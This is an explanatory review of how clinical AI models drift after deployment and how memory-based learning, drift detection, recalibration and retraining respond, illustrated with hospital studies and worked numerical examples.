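# Clinical AI that learns after deployment without retraining: patient drift, privacy and memory

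## What learning after deployment means for a clinical model

Clinical AI models are programs that take in facts about a patient, such as symptoms, test results and doctors' notes, and return a diagnosis, a risk estimate or a suggested treatment. Developers train them on past records, and a model usually stays the same once a hospital starts using it, even though patients get older, new tests come in, the record system changes, and diseases come and go with the seasons. Developers can retrain the model on newer records, but privacy rules, cost, the wait for patient outcomes and the need to test each new version often make this difficult. Since about 2023, researchers have been trying to leave the model unchanged and store notes from earlier cases, which the software then supplies to the model alongside later ones.

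*Joint Optimization of Reasoning and Dual-Memory for Self-Learning Diagnostic Agent* (Li, Du and Guo, April 2026) introduced a diagnostic agent called SEA. An agent is a language model, the type of program behind chatbots, run in a loop that lets it call tools, request information and read or write a memory. According to the paper's "Preliminaries" appendix, such an agent sees a stream of cases from one hospital, where the mix of diseases, the style of note-taking and clinical practice can all drift. A fixed model may do well on average and still fail repeatedly on a kind of case that keeps coming back. Retraining the model during use is often infeasible because of privacy, safety and day-to-day operations.

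Averages hide this sort of failure. Suppose a model sees 1,000 patients, 20 of whom have the same uncommon condition, and it misses all 20 while getting 90% of the others right. Its overall accuracy is 88.2%. If it had caught all 20, its accuracy would be 90.2%, a difference that is easy to overlook in a monthly report.

Li and colleagues assume this in their experiment and do not measure how often it happens in hospitals. The assumption is plausible, but the designers of medical agents have mostly not designed for it. Vatsal, Dubey and Singh (2026), in *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine*, reviewed 49 studies published between October 2023 and June 2025. In 48 of them, they found no working way to detect drift or respond to it, and in the other, only a partial one.

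### One patient, then another

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. A model is frozen if its weights do not change while it is in use. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) distinguishes three places where such a system can hold information: the weights, the model's current input, and outside stores such as logs and databases. According to Lin, people who believe that a chatbot learns from their chats and people who believe that it remembers nothing both confuse these places. From here on, "memory" means the outside stores, which affect an answer only when software copies some of their contents into the model's input.

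How doctors use a fixed model can greatly affect how well they diagnose. Lin describes two trials of GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, on the same written diagnostic cases. In the first, doctors with access to the model scored only 2 percentage points higher than doctors with conventional resources, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the second, the doctor and the model assessed each case independently, and then the model wrote a synthesis of the two assessments. Doctors using this procedure scored 82 to 85%, compared with 75% for doctors with conventional resources.

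An invented case shows how a memory works. One January evening, a man comes to an emergency department with headache, nausea and dizziness. He has no fever, and a finger sensor shows normal blood oxygen. The department's agent receives the triage note, searches its memory and finds nothing similar. The frozen model answers "viral illness". Two hours later, a doctor orders a blood test for carbon monoxide, which an ordinary finger sensor cannot distinguish from oxygen. The level is high because the man's gas heater is faulty. The doctor enters the right diagnosis, and the agent records the symptoms, its wrong answer and the correction.

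Nine days later, a woman from the same block of flats arrives with headache and vomiting. Retrieval, the step that selects stored items to show the model, brings up the man's record, and the software places it next to the woman's notes. The model, its weights unchanged, now ranks carbon monoxide poisoning first and suggests the blood test.

In symbols, patient number t brings a case x_t. The agent holds a memory M_t, retrieves a part of it, m_t, and gives an answer y_t. Feedback f_t comes back, and the agent updates the memory for patient t+1:

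m_t = Retrieve(x_t, M_t)

y_t = Model_θ(x_t, m_t)

M_(t+1) = Write(M_t, x_t, y_t, f_t)

The weights θ have no subscript t because nothing in the loop changes them. f_t arrives after y_t, so a patient's outcome can help only later patients.

*Memento-Skills* (2026), which presents an agent of this type for general tasks, contains a formula for how behaviour can change while the weights do not. In the notation above, the chance of an answer y is

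Σ_c μ(c | x_t, M_t) × p(y | x_t, c)

where the sum runs over the stored items c, μ is the chance of retrieving an item, and p is the chance that the frozen model gives the answer after reading the case together with that item. The function p never changes. The memory does, and so may μ. Suppose the model names carbon monoxide in 80 of 100 such cases with the man's record in front of it, and in 5 of 100 with an irrelevant record. If retrieval finds the right record nine times in ten, the agent names carbon monoxide in 72.5 cases of 100. If retrieval finds it one time in ten, the figure is 12.5. A good record that retrieval misses is worth very little.

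Designers disagree about what the agent should store. The man's record is case memory, a stored account of one past case with the answer and the feedback. The agent could instead store rule memory, a general instruction drawn from cases, such as "in the heating season, test for carbon monoxide when headache and nausea come without fever". SEA keeps both. *CASCADE* (Guo, Du and colleagues, 2026) stores only cases that the agent got right, so it would not have stored the man's missed diagnosis. *Learn Now, Use Next, Trust Later* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent use a new lesson on the current task, but the lesson must meet a higher standard before the agent can rely on it in later tasks.

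What an agent can learn also depends on the kind of feedback it gets. A verdict only marks its answer right or wrong, while a correction supplies the right answer. When an agent has to choose among 200 candidate diagnoses, as SEA does in its tests, a verdict of "wrong" rules out one and leaves 199. *Learning on the Job*, by Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), whose company sells agent memory, describes a system with this limit built in. After a failure with only a verdict, the agent may record what to avoid but may not assert what would have worked. Hospitals also have a third kind of feedback, the later clinical outcome, such as a biopsy result or a return visit. It can take weeks to arrive and can be ambiguous, since a patient who recovers may have had the illness the agent named or a different one that cleared up by itself.

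### Three kinds of change

Drift is a change over time in patients, records or practice that makes current data differ from the training data. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2025) classifies drift by which probability changes. Here x is the model's input and y, without a subscript, is the patient's true diagnosis or outcome.

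A change in P(x), or covariate shift, means that the inputs look different. This can happen because the patients change, as when the town around the hospital ages, or because the way they are recorded changes. The Boston hospital whose records Fernández-Narro and colleagues studied moved from the ninth to the tenth edition of the International Classification of Diseases, which increased the number of codes from about 13,000 to about 68,000. The same illness could then reach a model under a different code.

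A change in P(y) is a prevalence shift, meaning the disease becomes more or less common. Carbon monoxide poisoning, for example, becomes more common in a cold January. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* gives the example of a sudden shift, in which deaths from an infection fall once an effective vaccine arrives. Prevalence shift is probably the easiest of the three to handle. According to *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, developers can easily adjust for it in simple linear models, but the underlying change is in how common each cause of a disease is, which is harder to determine.

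In concept shift, P(y|x) changes, so the same findings point to a different outcome. Differences in local practice can cause this. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* describes a hospital that treats patients earlier and more aggressively than the one that supplied the training data. Fewer of its patients deteriorate from the same physiological state, so a model trained on the other hospital's data overestimates their risk.

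In practice these changes tend to occur together. *Evidence synthesis, digital scribes, and translational challenges for artificial intelligence in healthcare* describes how COVID-19 disrupted a sepsis alarm at one US hospital. The epidemic broke the link between fever and bacterial sepsis, daily alerts rose by 43% while true cases declined, and the hospital had to withdraw the tool. Both P(y) and P(y|x) had changed, and P(x) surely had too, because a new illness was causing fevers.

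Bayes' theorem explains part of the overlap:

P(y|x) = P(x|y) × P(y) / P(x)

Suppose headache and nausea without fever occur in 80% of patients with carbon monoxide poisoning and in 10% of everyone else. In summer, when one patient in 1,000 has been poisoned, a patient with those symptoms has a 0.8% chance of carbon monoxide poisoning. In a cold week when people are using faulty heaters and one patient in 50 has been poisoned, the chance is 14%. The poison affects the body in the same way, but the symptoms now call for a blood test. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* makes a similar point about inputs: an unmeasured factor can change both the patients' characteristics and what those characteristics predict.

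A memory of recent local cases can capture this kind of change, because every corrected case is a small sample of how findings and diagnoses currently go together. For the same reason, the memory can go out of date. The man's record, for example, becomes misleading once the landlord replaces the heaters.

### Retraining, guideline search and second thoughts

Deployment-time learning improves a system during use, through memory, prompts or retrieval, while the model's weights stay fixed. Retraining changes the weights, either from scratch or by fine-tuning, which continues training an existing model on new data. According to Tablan and colleagues, a weight update requires training infrastructure and a new round of evaluation and safety checks, and it risks catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old abilities as it gains new ones. That risk exists because, as Lin points out, fine-tuning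 alters the same weights that encode everything else the model has learned. By contrast, hospital staff can delete one bad memory entry without changing the others. Many organisations can also reach a model only through its vendor's online interface, and Guo and colleagues note that these users cannot update the weights.

The boundary between learning with and without retraining is less clear than the definition suggests. Li and colleagues first trained SEA's model to manage a memory and froze it only for the stream of test cases. CASCADE keeps the language model fixed but continues training a much smaller model that selects stored cases, so some weights still change. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) calls for research on memory and weight updates together.

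A model that searches a fixed library of guidelines gets help from outside its weights, but the library is the same for the thousandth patient as for the first. Tablan and colleagues used such a system as their control. Their agent served simulated bank customers, could search about 700 policy documents, and attempted each of 97 tasks four times. Without a memory, its success rate stayed flat from round to round. With a memory and only verdicts as feedback, one of the two models they tested succeeded 1.6 times as often as the control, and with corrections it succeeded 2.6 times as often. This is good evidence that adding a memory to a library can help. It is weaker evidence about new patients, because the agent repeated the same tasks and the correction after a failure contained the verified solution.

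Reconsidering a single case also doesn't count as deployment-time learning. Guo and colleagues distinguish their approach from methods such as Reflexion and TextGrad, which improve the answer to one question through repeated criticism and revision. If a doctor told the model three times to think again about the man with the headache, it might well arrive at carbon monoxide. But the system would keep no record of this, so it wouldn't help the woman nine days later.

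### Where the name and the idea come from

In May 2026, Guo and colleagues called deployment-time learning the third stage in a language model's life, after pretraining on a very large body of text and then fine-tuning. *Memento-Skills* had already listed it alongside those two stages in March. Usage is still unsettled, so readers who meet this term or the similar "test-time learning" have to check whether the method changes the model's weights. *Beyond Perplexity* (2026) uses "deployment-time learning" in evaluating test-time training, a family of methods that change weights during use, while Zhao, Li and colleagues use "test-time learning" for a method that keeps them fixed.

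The idea is older than language models. Case-based reasoning, a classic approach in AI, solves a new problem by drawing on similar past ones. Its four-step cycle is to retrieve a past case, reuse its solution, revise that solution to fit, and retain the result. A language model is well suited to the reuse and revise steps because it can rework a free-text record of one patient for another. *A Case-Based Persistent Memory for a Large Language Model* (2023) proposed combining case-based reasoning with language models. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *ExpeL*, built an agent that improved with experience without any change to its weights. *Memento* (2025) formalized the combination mathematically, with a bank of cases that each hold a situation, an action and a reward, and a learned policy for choosing among them. CASCADE builds on the same cycle.

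### Kinds of evidence

No single study can settle whether learning after deployment works in a hospital. Researchers can use old records to check whether a model's accuracy falls over the years, and can retrain the model on those records to measure how much of the loss new weights recover. Mathematical proofs give guarantees for a learning memory, but only under their assumptions. Stream tests, in which cases arrive one at a time with feedback after each, measure whether accuracy rises as the model sees more cases. Trials with another hospital's patients, or with deliberately faulty memories, test whether that gain persists. Separately, privacy law and medical-device regulation affect whether a hospital may keep such a memory and let it change while patients depend on it.

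## Observed drift in hospital models

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four clinical AI systems in routine use at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. System A predicted which ward patients would need intensive care within 24 hours, and System B predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. System C helped outpatient specialists make diagnoses, and System D used CT and MR scans to estimate a patient's risk of a bad outcome within 30 days. Nobody changed the models, their inputs or their alarm thresholds during the study, so any change in performance had to come from the patients, the data or the way staff worked.

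Kopanitsa tracked two properties that can come apart. Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients by risk. Its usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Calibration is how well predicted risks match what happens: of 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20%, about 20 should have the outcome. Statisticians check this by fitting a line,

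log-odds of actual risk = a + b × log-odds of predicted risk

where a well-calibrated model has an intercept a of 0 and a slope b of 1. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme. All four systems got worse on both measures:

| System | AUROC before use | AUROC, months 0–5 | AUROC, month 6 on | Slope before use | Slope, months 0–5 | Slope, month 6 on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
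| A (intensive care) | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| B (sepsis) | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| C (diagnosis) | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| D (scans) | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

System A's intercept ended at −0.36. If that intercept and the slope of 0.71 come from the same fitted line, about 65% of patients with a predicted risk of 80% needed intensive care, as did about 8% of those with a predicted risk of 5%. In Systems A and B, the AUROC fell by 0.01 in the first six months while the slope fell by 0.13, so a hospital that watched only the AUROC would have noticed almost nothing. Kopanitsa concludes that calibration fails first. System D fits that conclusion less well, because it lost the most AUROC of the four systems and its slope stayed closest to 1.

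Kopanitsa links most of the decline in the models' performance to documentation and software. Over time, more inputs were missing when the models ran, especially recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and unfinished nursing notes. The standardised coefficients relating missing inputs to the calibration slope ranged from −0.21 to −0.42 across the four systems. Those for patient demographics ranged from −0.03 to −0.06, and none differed clearly from zero.

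This is suggestive but doesn't show a cause. Missing data and miscalibration grew over the same months, and anything else that grew over those months would correlate with both. The pooled analysis included a term for time, which helps, but each system supplied only about two dozen monthly data points. Kopanitsa also excluded systems that staff were retraining or adjusting, so the results describe models that were left unchanged.

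### The live data feed

In *Mind the Performance Gap* (2021), Ötles, Oh and colleagues used a design that can separate the effects of time from those of software. Their model predicted which patients at the University of Michigan's hospital would catch *Clostridioides difficile*, a bowel infection that spreads in hospitals. They trained it on admissions from 2013 to 2017 and tested it on a research database covering July 2019 to June 2020. Then they ran it live for a year on 26,864 hospital stays, without showing the scores to clinicians. The AUROC fell from 0.778 in the earlier year to 0.767 in the live year.

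Afterwards they extracted the live year's patients again, this time from the research database, where the model scored 0.783. The subtraction goes as follows:

- whole gap: 0.778 − 0.767 = 0.011
- due to time: 0.778 − 0.783 = −0.005
- due to the data feed: 0.783 − 0.767 = 0.016

Given the same kind of data, the model ranked later patients slightly better than earlier ones, so the loss came from the live feed. Medication histories contributed most to the loss. For the first half of the year, replacing their live values with the database's values raised the AUROC from 0.769 to 0.787. The feed also failed outright on 10 of 356 days.

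The gap could be due to chance, since only 188 patients in the live year caught the infection and the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.033 to 0.056. Calibration also declined, and nearly all of that loss came with time. The Brier score, which averages the squared difference between the predicted risk and what happened, worsened from 0.163 to 0.189, and it was already 0.186 on the database's version of the later year. The paper's abstract attributes the gap mainly to infrastructure, which is correct for how the model ranks patients but not for the risks it predicts.

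An agent that saves cases as it sees them would probably also save the faults in the data feed. Data at Michigan took between a day and a week to reach the research database, so a record that an agent stored when it answered could lack facts that appeared in the patient's file days later.

### When a disease becomes rarer

The older evidence on calibration covers longer periods, and prevalence plays a bigger part in it. Sharon Davis of Vanderbilt University and her colleagues built models of hospital-acquired kidney injury from 2003 admissions to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals and tested them on later admissions up to 2012. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* recounts that the AUROC stayed around 0.75, but every model increasingly overestimated the risk. Over the same years, the share of patients with the injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. If nothing else had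 changed, Bayes' theorem implies that a predicted risk of 20% would have corresponded to an actual risk of about 17% by the end. But the patients were also older by then, and more of them had a history of diabetes or cancer.

In *Calibration Drift Among Regression and Machine Learning Models for Hospital Mortality*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2018) turned to deaths within 30 days and built seven types of model on 2006 admissions. Davis's thesis, *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, reports that all seven types kept their discrimination but lost calibration on both outcomes. Random forests and neural networks lost less calibration than regressions, so a more flexible model helps somewhat.

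EuroSCORE, a formula for the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery, drifted further. Across 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, the death rate fell from 4.1% to 2.8% while the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. Because the formula was fixed, predicted risk could rise only if patients' recorded risk factors worsened. Surgeons were evidently operating on riskier patients, and more of those patients were surviving. By the end, the formula predicted 2.7 times as many deaths as occurred, up from 1.4 times at the start. These results are old, but Kopanitsa's four systems lost calibration in much the same way within months.

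Prevalence also determines how many alarms are worth answering. Take a model with a sensitivity of 80%, so that it raises an alarm for 80% of patients who have the disease, and a specificity of 90%, so that it raises none for 90% of those who don't. The share of its alarms that are true is

(sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Among 1,000 patients at a prevalence of 10%, the model raises 80 true alarms and 90 false ones, so 47% of its alarms are true. At a prevalence of 2%, it raises 16 true alarms and 98 false ones, and the share drops to 14%. The AUROC can stay the same because it measures how well the model separates patients with the disease from those without it, regardless of how many are in each group.

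*Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022) describes a model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center that predicts whether a patient will think about or attempt suicide within 30 days. In its first year, staff would have had to screen about 19 flagged patients to find one true case. The number jumped in February 2021 because the medical center had started applying the model to a much broader group of patients, and from then on the monthly median was 136. Among the original kind of patients, the figure was 22. If sensitivity and specificity were the same in both groups, the outcome would have to be roughly seven times rarer in the broader one. Because the hospital's own decision produced this prevalence shift, retraining would have been an odd first response.

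A change in the mix of cases can lower accuracy in the same way. Suppose a model gets 40% of cases right on one recurring subtype and 90% on all others. When the subtype is 4% of cases, overall accuracy is

0.04 × 40% + 0.96 × 90% = 88%

and when it grows to 15% of cases, overall accuracy is

0.15 × 40% + 0.85 × 90% = 82.5%

The model is no worse on any kind of patient than before. With 100 patients a month, chance can move measured accuracy by about 6 points in either direction, so a small clinic could easily miss the change. A memory of past cases would be more useful once the subtype had become more common. If the memory raised accuracy on the subtype from 40% to 80%, overall accuracy would rise by 1.6 points while the subtype was rare and by 6 points after it had grown.

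### One sepsis model in many hospitals

Differences between hospitals can be as large as changes over time. *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* (Kelly, Karthikesalingam and colleagues, 2019) cites a chest X-ray model whose specificity at one fixed threshold ranged from 0.566 to 1.000 across five datasets. The share of normal images it wrongly flagged therefore ranged from zero to more than 40%.

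The best-known case is the sepsis model from Epic Systems, a US company that sells electronic health record software. Epic built the first version on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019. The AUROC was 0.63, while Epic's fact sheet gave a range of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. The model missed 1,709 of 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 67%, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all stays.

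The study cannot show that the difference was caused by drift between 2015 and 2019. Part of the disagreement was about what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise and of little clinical meaning.

Differences in local patients and practice probably explain more of the variation in the Epic sepsis model's performance than the passage of time does. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside evaluations of the first version produced AUROCs from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83. A comparison of nine hospitals found that the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several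 illnesses at once. The researchers suggest that sepsis may be hard to distinguish from a very sick patient's other conditions, according to Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022 and let hospitals tune it on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 encounters at four US health systems between August 2023 and March 2025. The new version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients, and was higher at every site. The 2021 result therefore doesn't describe Epic's current product, although more than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

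To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan would have had to raise an alarm at a score of 14, and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37. Even with thresholds tuned to each site, the share of alarms that were true ranged from 13% to 26%. Differences in sepsis prevalence don't fully explain this range. Among the patients analysed, MetroHealth in Cleveland had a lower sepsis rate than Michigan (1.8% against 4.1%), but a higher share of its alarms were true (20% against 13%) because the model's specificity was higher there (96% against 83%).

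Wong and colleagues also excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in their first hour, before a blood count was available, so the figures don't cover the infections that progressed fastest. Those patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site.

### Models that stayed stable

Some models hold up well for years. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) examined models for kidney injury, sepsis and delirium at different hospitals and found no significant change in AUROC over the years. Calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium. The researchers then asked whether the shift would have changed anyone's treatment for the worse, using decision curve analysis. This method counts the benefit of acting on a model's alarms at a chosen risk threshold t:

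net benefit = true alarms / n − (false alarms / n) × t / (1 − t)

where n is the number of patients. A doctor who would treat at a risk of 20% is accepting four false alarms for each true one, so each false alarm costs a quarter of what a true alarm is worth. The calibration shifts had no effect on the models' clinical utility by this measure.

Kopanitsa calls silent miscalibration a first-order safety risk, but the study measured how the models performed and did not examine what happened to patients. If a doctor acts when the estimated risk reaches 20%, a drop from 22% to 18% changes the decision, but a drop from 40% to 35% does not. Whether miscalibration harms patients therefore depends on how many of them have estimates near the threshold, which can't be determined from an average calibration slope.

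Davis and colleagues give another example of a stable model, LACE+, which predicts hospital readmissions. Researchers had developed it on patients in Ontario, and Vanderbilt calibrated it to its own patients. From January 2018, the ratio of observed to expected readmissions showed no significant trend for two and a half years. It may have declined in the last year of monitoring, which ended in March 2022. A decline could mean that the hospital became better at preventing readmissions or that the model started to overestimate them. The count also missed patients who went to a different hospital.

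These models differed in task, site and measure, so we can't infer a general rate of decay from them. The infection model at Michigan ran live from July 2020, during the pandemic, and its ability to rank patients by risk hardly declined. In Kopanitsa's study, System B's AUROC fell by 0.05 in under two years. A hospital can't predict which of these its own model will resemble.

### Detecting drift before the diagnoses arrive

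Measuring a model's accuracy requires knowing each patient's actual outcome or diagnosis. In Kopanitsa's organisation, this information took one to three days to arrive for transfers to intensive care and two to eight weeks for the diagnoses that System C supported. Researchers have therefore built detectors that monitor the incoming data and don't require diagnoses.

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, tested such detectors on 239,235 chest X-rays from before and after the arrival of COVID-19 at Trillium Health Partners, a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Canada. A fixed model checked each image for 14 findings. One detector compressed every image into a short list of numbers and compared the lists from two periods. Another ignored the images and compared the model's output scores, and a combined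 detector used both sources. All of them relied on a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy, which in its squared form is

MMD² = average k(old, old′) + average k(new, new′) − 2 × average k(old, new)

where k is a similarity score for two images. If nothing has changed, an old image resembles a new one as much as it resembles another old one, and the result is close to zero.

The combined detector caught the first COVID-19 wave and, with a delay, its end. The model's AUROC barely changed. Kore and colleagues then changed the mix of patients artificially to find how large a shift had to be for the detectors to catch it. A 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35 was enough, but for patients over 65 it took a 30% increase, and the researchers could not explain the difference. With 4,000 images, the combined detector caught a 40% increase in male patients, but with 500 it fell far short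 of detecting it. A small clinic might need months to collect 4,000 chest X-rays.

False alarms are a further problem. Kore and colleagues used the conventional 5% significance level without correcting for repeated tests. A hospital that ran one independent test a week at that level would expect two or three alarms a year even if nothing had changed.

A real change in the inputs may also do no harm, either because it doesn't affect the model's answer or because it brings in patients on whom the model does equally well. But a steady AUROC is only weak evidence that the model still works well. An average over 14 findings counts only mistakes about those findings, so if a new disease is not among them, the model can call a sick patient's lungs normal without lowering its score. The average can also hide changes in performance on the 14 findings themselves. When Kore and colleagues shifted the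 mix between hospital sites, the aggregate scores changed by less than 3%, while scores for individual findings were more sensitive.

*One-class support vector machines for detecting population drift* (Jones and Farrow, 2025) describes earlier work by Duckworth and colleagues in which a model for identifying high-risk emergency patients became less accurate after the COVID-19 pandemic began. Jones and Farrow's own detector is a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around the training records and classifies each new record individually as inside or outside it. They trained it on measurements of cell nuclei from 569 breast tumour samples, after adding synthetic malignant records to balance the benign and malignant classes.

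The researchers had no real drift to test on, so they simulated it. They placed artificial records just beyond the smallest and largest nuclei in the data and scattered them with random noise at three levels, with 10,000 records at each level. The detector passed 27 records as normal at the lowest noise level, 486 at the middle level and 851 at the highest, because they fell inside its boundary. It therefore flagged more than 91% of the drifted records even at the highest noise level.

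These shifts were easy to detect because each group started outside the range of the training data. Many of the flagged records would probably have been easy to diagnose, too. Jones and Farrow intended the records with large nuclei to represent later-stage patients with likely malignant tumours, and a classifier trained on the same data should readily label them malignant. They did not run a diagnostic model on the simulated records, so it is unknown whether the alarms would have prevented any mistakes. The method also misses changes in prevalence. If a clinic suddenly saw twice as many ordinary malignant tumours, the detector would raise no alarm because each tumour would fall inside the boundary.

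### From risk scores to language models

The models above turn measurements or images into scores, while an agent built on a language model reads notes and names a diagnosis. Some of this evidence therefore applies to such an agent better than the rest.

If an agent is right about 40% of the time on some subtype, its average accuracy will fall as that subtype becomes more common, whatever kind of model it uses. The problem of missing data very likely carries over to language models too, because a model can't reason about a laboratory result it hasn't received.

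The effect of coding changes is harder to judge. A conventional model has a fixed input for each diagnosis code, so when a hospital adopts a new coding system, the inputs for the old codes are left empty. A language model may handle the change well because it can use the description that accompanies an unfamiliar code. But it also processes the wording of the notes, which a model built on laboratory values does not, so a new note template or a new team's abbreviations might affect it more.

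The early warning that Kopanitsa found in calibration may not be available for an agent that simply answers "viral illness", because it gives no probability to compare with outcomes. Hospitals could ask the agent for a probability, but they would have to establish that its probabilities were informative before monitoring them for drift.

Direct evidence on drift in clinical language models is much scarcer, partly because the builders of medical agents have rarely looked for it, as Vatsal and colleagues found in their review. The hospital studies above don't settle SEA's assumption about recurring subtypes either. Kore and colleagues' scores for individual findings come closest. They show that an average can hide a failure on one kind of case, but not how often such a failure persists.

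The design that Ötles and colleagues used would work well for a language model. A hospital could run one frozen model silently on two successive years of patients, extract the second year's data again from its research database, and report accuracy separately for each common diagnosis. This would show how much of any loss in accuracy came from changes in the patients, how much came from the data feed, and which kinds of case a memory would need to fix.

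## Studies of retraining on hospital data

A hospital whose model has drifted can retrain it on data from recent patients. Li and colleagues, who built SEA, assume that this is often infeasible while a model is in use, but for some models it is routine. According to Davis and colleagues, the owners of the US National Surgical Quality Improvement Program's widely used surgical risk models update them twice a year.

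*Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* measured how much retraining improves a model that predicts at triage which emergency patients the hospital will admit. The researchers trained the model on visits from 2016 and 2017, then tested it on visits from 2018 to 2023. Without retraining, its AUROC averaged 0.875. Retraining every six months raised this to 0.893, and retraining every three months did no better, at 0.892. Half-yearly retraining also raised accuracy from 83.0% to 85.9%, or about three more correct predictions per 100 patients.

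Few models are as easy to retrain as this one, because a hospital soon knows whether it admitted each patient. The study was also a simulation, so the model's predictions did not affect who was admitted.

### Recalibration and refitting

The unchanged admission model ranked patients slightly better in the later years than in its training data, where its AUROC was 0.860, but its average daily bed error rose from 0.04 to 7.42. A hospital can often correct this kind of error without changing the model's weights.

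Recalibration adjusts a model's predicted risks after the model has produced them. The hospital takes recent patients whose outcomes it knows, fits the line that statisticians use to check calibration, and puts every later prediction through it:

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

Recalibrating System A, the intensive-care model in Kopanitsa's study, with its final intercept and slope would lower a predicted risk of 80% to 65% and leave a prediction of 20% almost unchanged, at 21%. If only the prevalence has changed, the hospital can keep the slope, b, at 1 and adjust only the intercept, a. For the fall in kidney injury at the Veterans Affairs hospitals, a would be about −0.23.

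Recalibration takes little effort because the hospital has to estimate only one or two numbers. But as long as b is positive, it leaves patients in the same order, so it can't improve the AUROC. To recover the discrimination that System A lost, the hospital would have to refit the model, which means estimating its weights again on newer data.

Kelly and colleagues mention testing procedures for choosing an update, from simple recalibration to full retraining. These procedures fit each candidate on some of the recent patients, compare the candidates on the rest, and choose the simplest one that is not clearly worse than any more complicated one. Someone must still judge whether to update at all when the improvement is statistically significant but too small to affect anyone's care, which Davis and colleagues list as an open question.

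### Late and missing outcomes

Every update depends on knowing patients' outcomes. Delays of days or weeks in learning them, like those in Kopanitsa's organisation, slow retraining but don't prevent it. Suppose a hospital retrains a model of 30-day risk every three months. The most recent data it can use are already 30 days old, and by the next update they are four months old. This delay is acceptable when the patient population changes slowly, but not in an epidemic.

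Definitions can also change. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* gives the example of sepsis, which international guidelines redefined in 2016. Models trained on the old definition performed erratically against the new one. Before retraining such a model, a hospital would have had to relabel its earlier patients under the new definition.

Outcomes that never arrive are harder to deal with. Often only some patients get the test that would settle the diagnosis, a problem researchers call selective labels. Suppose 1,000 people come to an emergency department with headache, and 30 of them have carbon monoxide poisoning. Doctors test the 100 patients they most suspect of having it and find 20 cases. The other 10 poisoned patients go home with a diagnosis of viral illness.

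If the hospital retrains only on the patients it tested, the model learns from a group in which 20% were poisoned, although the true rate is 3%. If the hospital counts everyone else as healthy, the model learns that the 10 missed patients were healthy too. Those are probably the patients with the least typical symptoms, so the new model would be even less likely to suggest a test for the next patient like them. Testing a random sample of the remaining patients would correct the labels, but finding one more case would take about 90 blood tests.

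### Alarms that prevent the outcome

A model that helps patients also changes the records used to train its successor. For example, a ward might have 1,000 patients a year, 100 of whom have high blood lactate, a warning sign. Without early treatment, 50 of those 100 will collapse, as will 18 of the other 900. A model trained on records from such a year estimates the risk of collapse at 50% for patients with high lactate and 2% for everyone else, and it raises an alarm when the estimated risk is 10% or more.

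In the model's first year of use, doctors respond to every alarm and prevent 48 of the 50 collapses. The hospital then retrains the model on that year's records, in which only 2 of the 100 patients with high lactate collapsed. The new model treats high lactate as harmless and raises no alarm.

| Year | Estimated risk with high lactate | Alarm | Collapses among the 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
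| 1 | no model yet | no | 50 |
| 2 | 50% | yes | 2 |
| 3 | 2% | no | 50 |

Training on all the years so far, instead of only the latest, delays the failure. The estimated risk drops to 26% after one year of alarms and falls below 10% only after six. The failure would also come later if treatment worked less often. If doctors had prevented only 5 of the 50 collapses, the retrained model would still estimate the risk at 45%.

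The new model's estimate of 2% is correct while doctors receive the old model's alarms, but becomes wrong when the hospital switches the old model off. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) describes the general problem. The existing score prompts treatment that affects outcomes, so a score that replaces it is miscalibrated.

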